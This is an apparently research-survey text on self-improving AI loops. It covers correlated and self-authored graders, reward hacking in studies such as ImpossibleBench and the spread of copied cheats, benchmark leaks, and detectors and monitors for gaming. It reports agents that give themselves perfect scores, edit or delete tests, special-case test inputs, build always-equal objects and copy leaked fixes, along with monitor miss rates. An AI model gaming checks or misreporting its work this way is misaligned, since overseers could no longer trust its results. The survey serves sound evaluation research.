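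Designers often try to fix an unreliable grader by asking it several times. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that if each run of a checker is right at least two times in three, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). For 101 runs, this is below 0.4%. But Lu points out that correlated calls to a judge break the proof's assumption of independence. If each grader's error has variance τ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of M graders has error variance

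$$\tau^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten grades reduces the error variance only to 55% of a single grader's, and no number of graders reduces it below half. Ten calls to the same model may agree because they all make the same mistake.

Errors that a system shares with its grader also build up over rounds. Suppose a system keeps a library of worked examples and spoils 5% of the sound ones each round. A grader that makes the same mistakes corrects none of the spoiled examples, so after ten rounds about 40% of the library is wrong. An independent grader that finds and corrects 80% of the bad examples each round would hold the figure at about 1%.

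Even with a sound grader, a system's pass rate can rise because it searches faster, without it becoming able to solve more problems. Lu tested two ways of searching for repairs to small logical programs. Both could solve the same 2,187 problems, but the method that kept a record of inputs on which earlier attempts had failed needed about 10 checks per problem on average, while the other needed 1,094. Similarly, a story-writing system could become much faster at producing stories its own judge scores highly while the judge's standard for a good story stays the same.

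### A model of self-play

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, models a loop as a generator that produces outputs, a verifier that scores them and an updater that changes the system. Let F be the system's performance on an external set of tasks, and let g* be the gradient of F. The loop cannot see g*, so it moves along an estimate:

$$\hat{g} = \rho\, g^* + \xi_G + \xi_V + b$$

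The alignment coefficient ρ lies between −1 and 1 and describes how well the internal score tracks external performance. The terms ξ_G and ξ_V are random noise from generation and verification, and b is a bias that pushes consistently in one direction.

A step of size η gains ηρ‖g*‖² on average if the bias is negligible. It also loses something to curvature, since a long step can overshoot. If L is the greatest curvature along the way and the two kinds of noise are uncorrelated, the expected gain is positive whenever

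$$\rho\,\|g^*\|^2 > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2\|g^*\|^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2\right)$$

where σ_G² and σ_V² are the variances of the noise. The table gives the lowest alignment that guarantees a gain when g* has length 1 and ηL is 0.1.

| Case | Alignment needed |
|---|---|
| Both noise variances are 4 | 0.41 |
| The same, with a noiseless verifier | 0.20 |
| The same as the first case, with half the step size | 0.20 |
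| The same as the first case, with perfectly correlated noise | 0.83 |

Chojecki's theorem assumes that generation noise and verification noise are uncorrelated, so it doesn't cover the last row. Adding a term for their correlation to the same calculation doubles the alignment needed, because errors that would partly cancel now add up.

The theorem guarantees an expected gain when the inequality holds. Performance may still improve when it fails, because L is a worst case and the real curvature may be milder. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Chojecki's description of the threshold as the approximate point where expected gain crosses zero. It also implies that any positive alignment is enough if the steps are small enough. This weakens Chojecki's argument that a model that simply asks itself "Is this correct?" will usually fail to improve, because that argument depends on an unmeasured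 claim about realistic step sizes.

For self-grading, the theorem's most important assumption is that bias is negligible, because this excludes the error such a system is most likely to make, a blind spot shared by the writer and the grader. A shared blind spot pushes every update in the same direction, so it is part of the bias b and does not average out. If ρ is 0.6 and the bias has length 0.7 and points directly against g*, even the smallest step lowers performance on average.

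Chojecki adds a rule for how alignment changes during a run:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dr} \approx -\gamma \left\| \frac{d\theta}{dr} \right\|$$

Here θ is the state of the system, r is the computation spent and γ is a positive constant. Alignment falls in proportion to the distance the system has moved. If alignment starts at 0.9 and γ is 0.1, it would reach the 0.41 threshold after about 4.9 units of distance. Larger steps cover that distance in fewer updates and raise the threshold.

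Chojecki presents this rule as a heuristic and doesn't derive it. Real alignment may fall much more suddenly, as it did when the C compiler search selected the program with stored results. Chojecki also suggests that new human data, a stronger teacher or a richer verifier can bring alignment back toward 1, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### Self-rewarding models and retrained graders

In an early and influential experiment, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them out of five. They then trained the model to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones, and repeated the process with the new model as both writer and judge. Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. When judging answers, its agreement with human rankings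 also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the test used a language-model judge of a kind known to favour long answers.

Pan, He and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). A language model revised essays using comments and scores from a judge based on the same model. The judge's scores kept improving while human ratings stalled or fell. The model's weights did not change, so the divergence came entirely from the exchange between writer and judge. Its severity depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the two roles shared. The effect of sharing context fits the idea that a grader that has seen the writer's reasoning is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

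In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested the obvious response, retraining the grader between rounds, using simulated preferences in place of people. With new comparisons each round, the reward model came closer to the true preferences and the policy exploited it less. The gains shrank with each round, as Gao and colleagues' earlier calculation for repeated retraining would suggest.

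The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far optimization could go, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. New labels can therefore correct the grader without undoing what the policy learned from the old one. A loop that always builds on the previous round's winner is exposed to this problem. The experiment is only indirect evidence about fresh human labels because it used simulated preferences, whereas human labelers can get tired, change their standards or reward a persuasive mistake.

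### Agents that write their own tests

Two studies from July 2026 measured what happens when an agent decides whether its own changes are improvements. Guo, Cao and colleagues (*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, 2026) asked language models to write programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could edit both the game-playing program and the tests that scored it. The researchers then tested the final program on 30 complete games, under conditions the agent could not see, such as a game that sometimes repeated the previous action.

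GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program | Its score for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Across seven models and five games, every final self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. Some agents never found a useful strategy, and others found one but later overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing almost all of its own tests throughout. This can happen without cheating, because a bad program can pass tests that check the wrong conditions.

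Restricting how the agents wrote tests helped little. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and another required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of six models ended with a lower average Breakout score than without protection. A test can become stricter about conditions that rarely arise in the real game, and a program can beat a trivial baseline and still be worse than the version it replaces.

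Guo and colleagues then added a hidden outside audit. It ran the current program and the proposed replacement on games the agent could not see, and the agent learned only whether the change was accepted. If the replacement was clearly worse, the system restored the old program and tests. The audit tolerated small drops in score to allow for random variation. Over a long run, these drops could accumulate because each replacement is compared with the current version. With a 10% allowance, ten successive changes could each lose 10% and leave the program with 35% of its original score.

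The audit improved the average Breakout score for all six models, but two of the experiments suggest very different reasons for the improvement. The table compares the audit with a gate that used the agent's own tests and also restored the old version after a rejection. The first results column averages the five models that finished under all three arrangements.

| Gate | Main experiment | Equal number of proposals, four models |
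|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Agent's own tests, with restoration | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Outside audit, with restoration | 21.6 | 15.4 |

In the main experiment, using the agents' own tests as a gate didn't help, while using the audit more than doubled the score. But the number of proposals was not equal, so extra searching may explain some of the difference. When the researchers equalized it, the agents' own tests provided about four-fifths of the audit's gain. Both gates nearly eliminated the loss between a program's best and final scores, which averaged 6.9 points without a gate, 0.5 with the agents' own tests and 0.4 with the audit. Most of the benefit in that comparison came from the ability to reject a change and go back.

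The audit's remaining lead of 1.5 points is small compared with the variation between runs in the main experiment. But Guo and colleagues call the equalized comparison a pilot, so it is too early to conclude that an outside check is unnecessary. Together, the two results are stronger evidence for restoring earlier versions than for any estimate of how much the outside check adds.

The agent needed very little information from the audit, which returned one accept-or-reject decision per round, or ten over a run. Showing the agent the audit's scores never raised the average result. For the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the average was 35.1 with the scores hidden and 12.7 with them visible. This is weak evidence that hiding the scores helped, because the hidden-score runs varied by ±26 points.

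The audit was also a proxy. In a longer DeepSeek run, the audit accepted a change that raised its own measure from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 proposals, which prevented further damage but kept the program at the lower true score.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that sees only what the agent sees. Let α be the chance that it rejects a good change and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

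$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different good and bad changes look in the available evidence. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the evidence always separates them. With a distance of 0.2, at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more, however clever the gate is. The theorem doesn't establish that an agent's own evidence is usually this poor. It does explain why more careful grading cannot help when the evidence itself fails to separate good changes from bad ones.

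### Self-report, a stronger judge and outside evaluation

The other July study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), tests whether a better judge could replace outside evidence. An agent repeatedly revised its work on an open-ended task, and a user simulator that the agent could not access measured the result. Park and Choi kept the agent and its tools the same and changed only who decided whether to keep each revision.

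The agent rated its revision an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the simulated users' measure stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. A gate that relied on the agent's ratings therefore accepted every revision, and later changes lowered the result by 19% from the best the loop had reached.

A stronger judge, which read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, did better than that standard. Still, 44% of the revisions it accepted had made the outcome worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Park and Choi rejected their preregistered hypothesis that such a judge would close the gap with outside evaluation.

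The outside arm beat self-report. In its original form, it used the simulated users' results to decide which revisions to keep and also gave the agent those results as feedback, and either could have helped. Park and Choi therefore ran a version that told the agent only the decision. The average outcome was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the results. This suggests that selecting revisions accounted for most of the improvement, although the experiment was a small pilot. The result is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that an agent gained nothing from seeing the audit's scores.

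When the same judge could verify a task's success from the work itself, it stopped accepting false progress altogether. Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can observe matters more than how capable it is. For example, a judge cannot tell from a report claiming more users whether those users exist.

That distinction is less clear for writing. A judge can read the whole story, but readers' considered response to it is not in the text. A better judge might predict that response well for familiar kinds of story and badly for new ones. Advice is closer to Park and Choi's main case because its effects come later.

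The authors first saw this pattern in a real deployment, over six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop approved every cycle it evaluated while outcomes stagnated, and its behaviour changed when they tied the reward to outside results. Because this was one deployment with no comparison group, they treat it as motivation for the experiment. The experiment used one agent and simulated users, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems.

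### Improvements that reverse after release

An outside evaluator can still choose the wrong change. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines improvement fidelity as the extent to which changes a verifier rates as better are also better once in use. The verifier in the paper's experiments is fixed and separate from the agent, so self-grading does not cause these failures. They affect any loop that chooses among successive versions, including one that grades itself.

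A verifier's accuracy across all versions is weak evidence of its accuracy on proposed changes. Suppose 100 versions have true qualities evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the verifier's only mistake is to swap the scores of the 50th and 51st. Its average error is 0.0002, and its ranking correlates almost perfectly with the true one. But if the loop is at the better of those two versions and proposes the other, the verifier always approves the worse version. A loop is likely to encounter such pairs because it searches for versions the verifier rates higher.

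A stronger condition avoids this. If the verifier's score for every version is within ε of the truth, its estimate of a change is within 2ε, so it always gets the direction right for changes larger than 2ε. A judge accurate to within 3 points out of 100 could be relied on for gains above 6 points. Late rounds of a self-improving loop often produce much smaller gains, which the judge could mistake for losses.

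A change that helps at first can also become harmful as the environment responds to it. Wang and colleagues tested this in Leduc, a small form of poker, by letting the opponent adapt to the agent's new strategy. Of the changes that the verifier preferred, 2.5% did harm when the opponent adapted for one step and 51.7% when it adapted for eight. In 51 of 90 test cases from two poker games and a set of social games, the verifier's top choice was not among the truly best choices.

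PIVOT-KG spends a limited number of expensive tests on the candidates where a result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four tests, its choice fell short of the best candidate by an average of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. It also helped in Leduc poker, but barely in Kuhn poker. In the social games, the main result was inconclusive, and the method did worse than even spreading in one secondary comparison. It helps only when the expensive test is precise enough to separate the leading candidates.

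All of these experiments are simulations with defined scores. In writing, the corresponding response would come from readers as they tire of a literary device, so a change could pass even an unbiased outside test before readers have tired of the device.

### Copying an accepted shortcut

Agents in a loop can learn what the grader will pass from the loop's record of accepted work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond to such a record in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the test pass.

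The results come from several experiments, most of them with the model GPT-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |

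The last case is the closest to a self-improving loop, in which an agent builds on its own accepted work. The same cheat spread even more readily when the record attributed it to a teammate, and all 84 agents cheated.

In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without an example from the researchers. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. In a team whose instructions omitted it, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

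Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The record showed them a method that worked on the test, however it was labeled. Warnings helped more if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

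These rates may not be typical of ordinary work, because the faulty test made cheating the only way to pass. They also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

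Every model in these experiments had fixed weights, so a cheat could spread only through what an agent read. Clearing the conversation removed most of the effect. If a loop trained on its accepted solutions, the shortcut could enter the model's weights, and clearing the conversation would not remove it. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour.

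## How to tell real improvement from gaming

If a model has learned a shortcut, the designer cannot detect it from the score used to train the model. The designer needs a comparison in which real improvement and gaming would give different results.

### Two score curves

The usual check plots the proxy score and a gold score over a run. If the gold score falls while the proxy rises, the run has probably stopped being faithful. An obvious objection is that the gold judge has biases too, but this matters only if the judge's average error changes during the run. Let T be the average target value, e the gold judge's average error and G = T + e the gold score. Between two saved versions of the model,

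$$\Delta G = \Delta T + \Delta e$$

A constant bias in the judge shifts the whole gold-score curve up or down without changing its direction. If the judge marks every response two points too low, for example, Δe is zero, so the gold score can fall only if the target falls.

A judge's error can change even if its preferences don't. Suppose the gold judge deducts a point for every 100 words, readers don't mind length, and training makes the stories 300 words longer and two points better. The gold score falls by one point while the target rises by two. The error grows because the policy has moved toward text that the judge undervalues. Comparing texts of similar length would help separate this error from a real decline.

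A rising gold score is only limited evidence of real improvement, because the proxy and gold judges may both overrate ornate prose. If both scores are rising, a widening gap between them isn't by itself evidence against faithfulness. The exploitation rate for rubric verifiers compares the proxy and gold judgments on each criterion. The self-internalization gap doesn't require a gold judge, but it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

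Random variation can also create a false peak. If a designer grades 20 saved versions of equal quality, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, and later versions will appear to decline. Regrading the apparent peak and the final version on new prompts removes this illusion.

### Hidden tests

If the visible score rises but the score on a hidden test does not, that counts against faithfulness, provided the hidden test is large enough to detect a gain. For a pass rate p on n independent cases, the standard error is

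$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a pass rate of 70%, this gives:

| Hidden cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 50–90% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61–79% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% |

With 20 cases, a ten-point gain or loss could easily be chance. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many cases, and cases that tend to fail together provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

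Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes a small test more informative. Suppose the old version passes 70 of 100 cases, and the new one fixes 14 failures but breaks 4 cases that used to pass, raising the pass rate to 80%. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 100 cases, the difference would have a standard error of about 6.1 points, so a ten-point gain could still be luck. On shared cases the standard error is about 4.1 points, because the 82 cases with unchanged results add no noise.

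Hidden tests cannot detect a fault that neither the visible nor the hidden cases cover, or an exploit that works on a judge that scores both sets. A low score on the hidden tests doesn't prove gaming, because the agent may lack the skill, as some apparently did in SpecBench.

### How a hidden test loses its value

A loop can overfit to a hidden test if it uses the results to choose which candidates to keep. In Lu's example, the test is one task drawn at random from a list of, say, ten, and each of ten candidates can do only one task, a different one for each candidate. The first candidate has a one-in-ten chance of passing. If the first nine fail, the tenth is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

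Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to demonstrate the problem. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout (hidden) cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation of chance variation, then predicted the label by a vote of up to 500 of them. Accuracy measured on the holdout set was more than 63%.

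About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes pass the selection rule by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but together they give an accuracy of about 63% on the holdout cases. On new cases, the advantage disappears. The analyst used the holdout labels only to decide which attributes to keep, never for training, just as a self-improving loop uses hidden scores when it promotes the candidate with the best one.

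The damage depends on how much information each test gives the loop. Suppose a bad candidate, fixed in advance, has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck. Ten accept-or-reject answers can form 1,024 sequences, so the loop could produce at most 1,024 different next candidates. The chance that its next candidate is bad and passes by luck is therefore at most about one in a thousand. If each test instead returns an exact score out of 100, ten tests allow more than 10²⁰ sequences, so the bound exceeds one and is useless.

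Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method called Thresholdout. When a candidate's training and holdout scores roughly agree, Thresholdout confirms the training score and reveals almost nothing else. When they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The method can answer very many questions, but each overfitted proposal uses up part of a limited budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) returns only yes-or-no answers, partly to avoid this limit.

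By the theorem's formula, Thresholdout needs about 1.7 million holdout cases to guarantee answers to 1,000 questions within ten points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest budget for overfitting. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and looser settings prevented overfitting in their experiment with 10,000 cases.

Fresh cases for every decision avoid the problem of reuse. For this situation, Lu gives a rule for accepting a change. With m new cases, scores between 0 and 1, and a chance of at most δ of accepting a change that brings no real gain, the average gain must exceed

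$$b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here b is an allowance for the difference between the test and real use. If b is zero and δ is 5%, the observed gain must exceed 24 points with 100 cases and 7.7 points with 1,000. If the 5% risk is split equally across ten decisions, with 1,000 cases for each, the threshold rises to 10.3 points. The rule assumes little about how scores vary, so it is cautious and will reject many real improvements.

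For a subjective target, the hard part is choosing b. If a judge scores every case as an improvement but readers find the results worse, testing more cases only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The designer can estimate b only by consulting readers.

### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

One way to detect gaming is to give an agent tests it cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took competition problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software from SWE-bench, then used a model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single test required a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct answer was 2. In the other, two tests required different results for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and report any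 flaw, so they could pass only by breaking these instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the test inputs. Agents also created objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different outputs. These models date from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

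A model's pass rate on impossible tasks also depends heavily on its instructions, and can depend on whether it is allowed to stop and ask for human help. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed as many as 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. The instructions made no significant difference on the original, solvable problems. On the SWE-bench version, letting the agent stop and ask for help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

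The test depends on the tasks being impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded an altered task if either the original fix or the unchanged program passed it. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong test and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions, so the researchers could not check its tasks this way.

A high pass rate doesn't show that the agent games tasks it could solve honestly. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also point out in *EvilGenie* that correcting a plainly wrong test may be what a user wants, unless the instructions forbid it. A pass rate of zero isn't conclusive either, since an agent may recognize the contradiction as a trap, or try to cheat and fail.

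Impossible requests could be used to test the judge in a writing loop, such as a prompt to summarize an attached report when nothing is attached. Any summary that scored well for accuracy would have exploited the judge, because an honest response could only point out that the report was missing. These requests can reveal whether the judge rewards invented content, but they cannot detect dull or overwritten prose.

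### Closing a leak

A designer who suspects a particular shortcut can block it and measure how far the score falls. In benchmarks built from old software bugs, for example, a model can often look up the real fix on the web or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-software company Cursor, Jain reran two of these benchmarks with the history removed and internet access limited to downloading packages.

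These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at its highest listed effort setting:

| Model | Ordinary score | Restricted score | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the ordinary score rose by almost 15 points and the restricted score by 6. The restrictions removed about 60% of the apparent improvement, but a real improvement remained. They also changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points without the restrictions but trailed it by more than 4 with them.

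The fall in score can understate how often a model used the shortcut. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 dropped 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. A model that audited the original runs judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix, which amounts to about 55 of the 87 points. If the audit was accurate, Opus 4.8 could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the shortcut.

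*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports something similar from its repair of the same benchmark. A frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked access. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, because an agent that solves a task once will not always solve it again. Rerunning the tasks the model solved without copying would show how many failures to expect from chance. Comparing whole-benchmark scores, as Jain did, largely avoids this problem because some tasks that failed before will succeed by chance, offsetting the new failures.

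Cursor sells coding agents and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to criticize public ones. However, its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. According to a blog, a separate academic study, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), found a similar drop of 21.48 points for one of the highest-ranked models after the researchers closed four kinds of leak.

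A drop in score doesn't necessarily indicate misconduct. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched a project's history for a bug's issue number and found the original fix. A human developer would reasonably do the same. The benchmark was at fault for supplying the fix along with the bug, but the score was still a misleading measure of the ability to repair new bugs. Blocking internet access can also lower a score by removing legitimate help, such as documentation.

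A score may still be inflated by leaks even if it falls only slightly when one is blocked. Web search and version history can lead to the same fix, so blocking only one may change little. A model may also have access to a leak it isn't using. When researchers told four Qwen models about the version history, all four scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Blocking leaks also doesn't remove anything the model memorized in training.

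The same approach works on prose, but it only finds shortcuts that somebody has thought to remove. In Wahi's compliance loop, a designer could have deleted the stock opening from every explanation and graded the rest again. If the score had collapsed while readers lost nothing of value, the gain would have come from the opening.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also create the gaming themselves, so that they know what to look for. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions. One judge gave an ordinary rubric score, and another detected a planted feature. The training reward was

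$$\text{proxy} = \text{ordinary score} + 0.5 \times \text{planted feature}$$

where the planted feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a blessing and explicit self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see which one was driving the total.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. Typically, the proxy score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of hacking to when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had crossed set thresholds.

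| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, hacking began sooner for features with a higher odds ratio, perhaps because training reinforced those features along with the good answers they appeared in. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but they show that hacking can first appear more than 400 steps into a run.

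On HealthBench, two of the three hacked runs improved on the starting model but lost most of the gain from training without a planted bias. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training without the bias raised this to 47.4. The run that rewarded particular words reached 44.4 and the one that rewarded blessings reached 43.2, while the self-praise run fell to 36.1. Comparing the first two runs only with the starting model would have missed the lost gain.

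Another automatic judge could have missed the damage. The instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bias saw its score fall from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may have rewarded the same habits.

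They also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the start of hacking without seeing the separate scores. Its best version's estimates were off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure false alarms. The ordinary score also came from a model judge with its own undetected biases. Planting a bias makes one error visible, but real judges have several at once that nobody has listed.

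### Checking detectors against human review

Human review is another way to test a detector. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a workspace where the agents could easily copy answers from the tests or edit the test files. The researchers then compared hidden tests, an alarm for changes to the test files, and language-model judges that read the submitted code.

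Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning partial solutions that happened to fit the tests. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude, passed all the hidden tests. Some hacking also occurred in submissions that failed the visible tests, so examining only passing code would miss it.

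The file alarm caught changes that were undesirable but did not inflate the score. In five cases, Gemini deleted test files, but only after its solution had passed. In another, it edited the test program, although its final solution was correct.

The model judges did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. This result is uncertain because there were only 12 known cases of hacking, and the researchers systematically reviewed only submissions that some detector had flagged. A case that every detector missed would not count as an error. Larger programs seem harder to judge. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

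When cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found 18 cases of hacking in 789 runs by GPT-5. They also give METR's error rates for a model monitor, which missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the monitor would catch 15 hacks across all 789 runs and raise about 35 false alarms, so only about 30% of the flagged runs would be real cases.

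Some detectors use evidence other than the final answer to identify hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures reasoning effort by cutting off a model's written reasoning at different points, making the model answer immediately and checking how often the answer passes. A model with a shortcut can often pass after very little reasoning, but so can a model that already does the task easily. Early success is therefore suspicious only if a comparable model that isn't hacking needs more reasoning. The measure is also harder to apply to fiction, where an early draft may deserve a good score.

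Probes can look for signs of hacking before it happens. In coding experiments from June 2026, researchers tested whether a model could distinguish solutions that a flawed test would accept from solutions that were correct. This ability appeared before sustained hacking, and its strength predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become. Suppressing the related patterns in the model's internal activity reduced hacking. But the ability persisted even when a reward for correct work kept the model from hacking openly, so a high probe score is a warning and does not prove gaming.

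How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a headline result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR does not consider these figures robust.

An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose an agent completes four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon can exaggerate such differences, because it is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%. If a model already completes most of the available tasks, that length is close to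 or beyond the longest task, and a modest change in the success rate can move it by many hours.

### Blind comparison by outsiders

For a subjective target, these methods can expose particular kinds of gaming, but none can establish that the work got better. That takes a comparison by readers who don't know which version wrote each text and who didn't help shape the proxy. People who wrote the rubric are likely to look for the qualities they listed and overlook the ones they left out. In the planted-bias study, for example, five of the study's own authors did the audit. They were suited to checking whether a known shortcut was visible, but their audit could not show whether ordinary users found the answers worse.

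Before seeing any results, the designer should choose the readers whose judgment counts, then show them outputs from new prompts in random order. The outputs should come from the first and last versions and one from the middle of the run, to detect a late decline. If readers prefer the earlier text but the proxy scores the later text higher, that is direct evidence against faithfulness over that part of the run.

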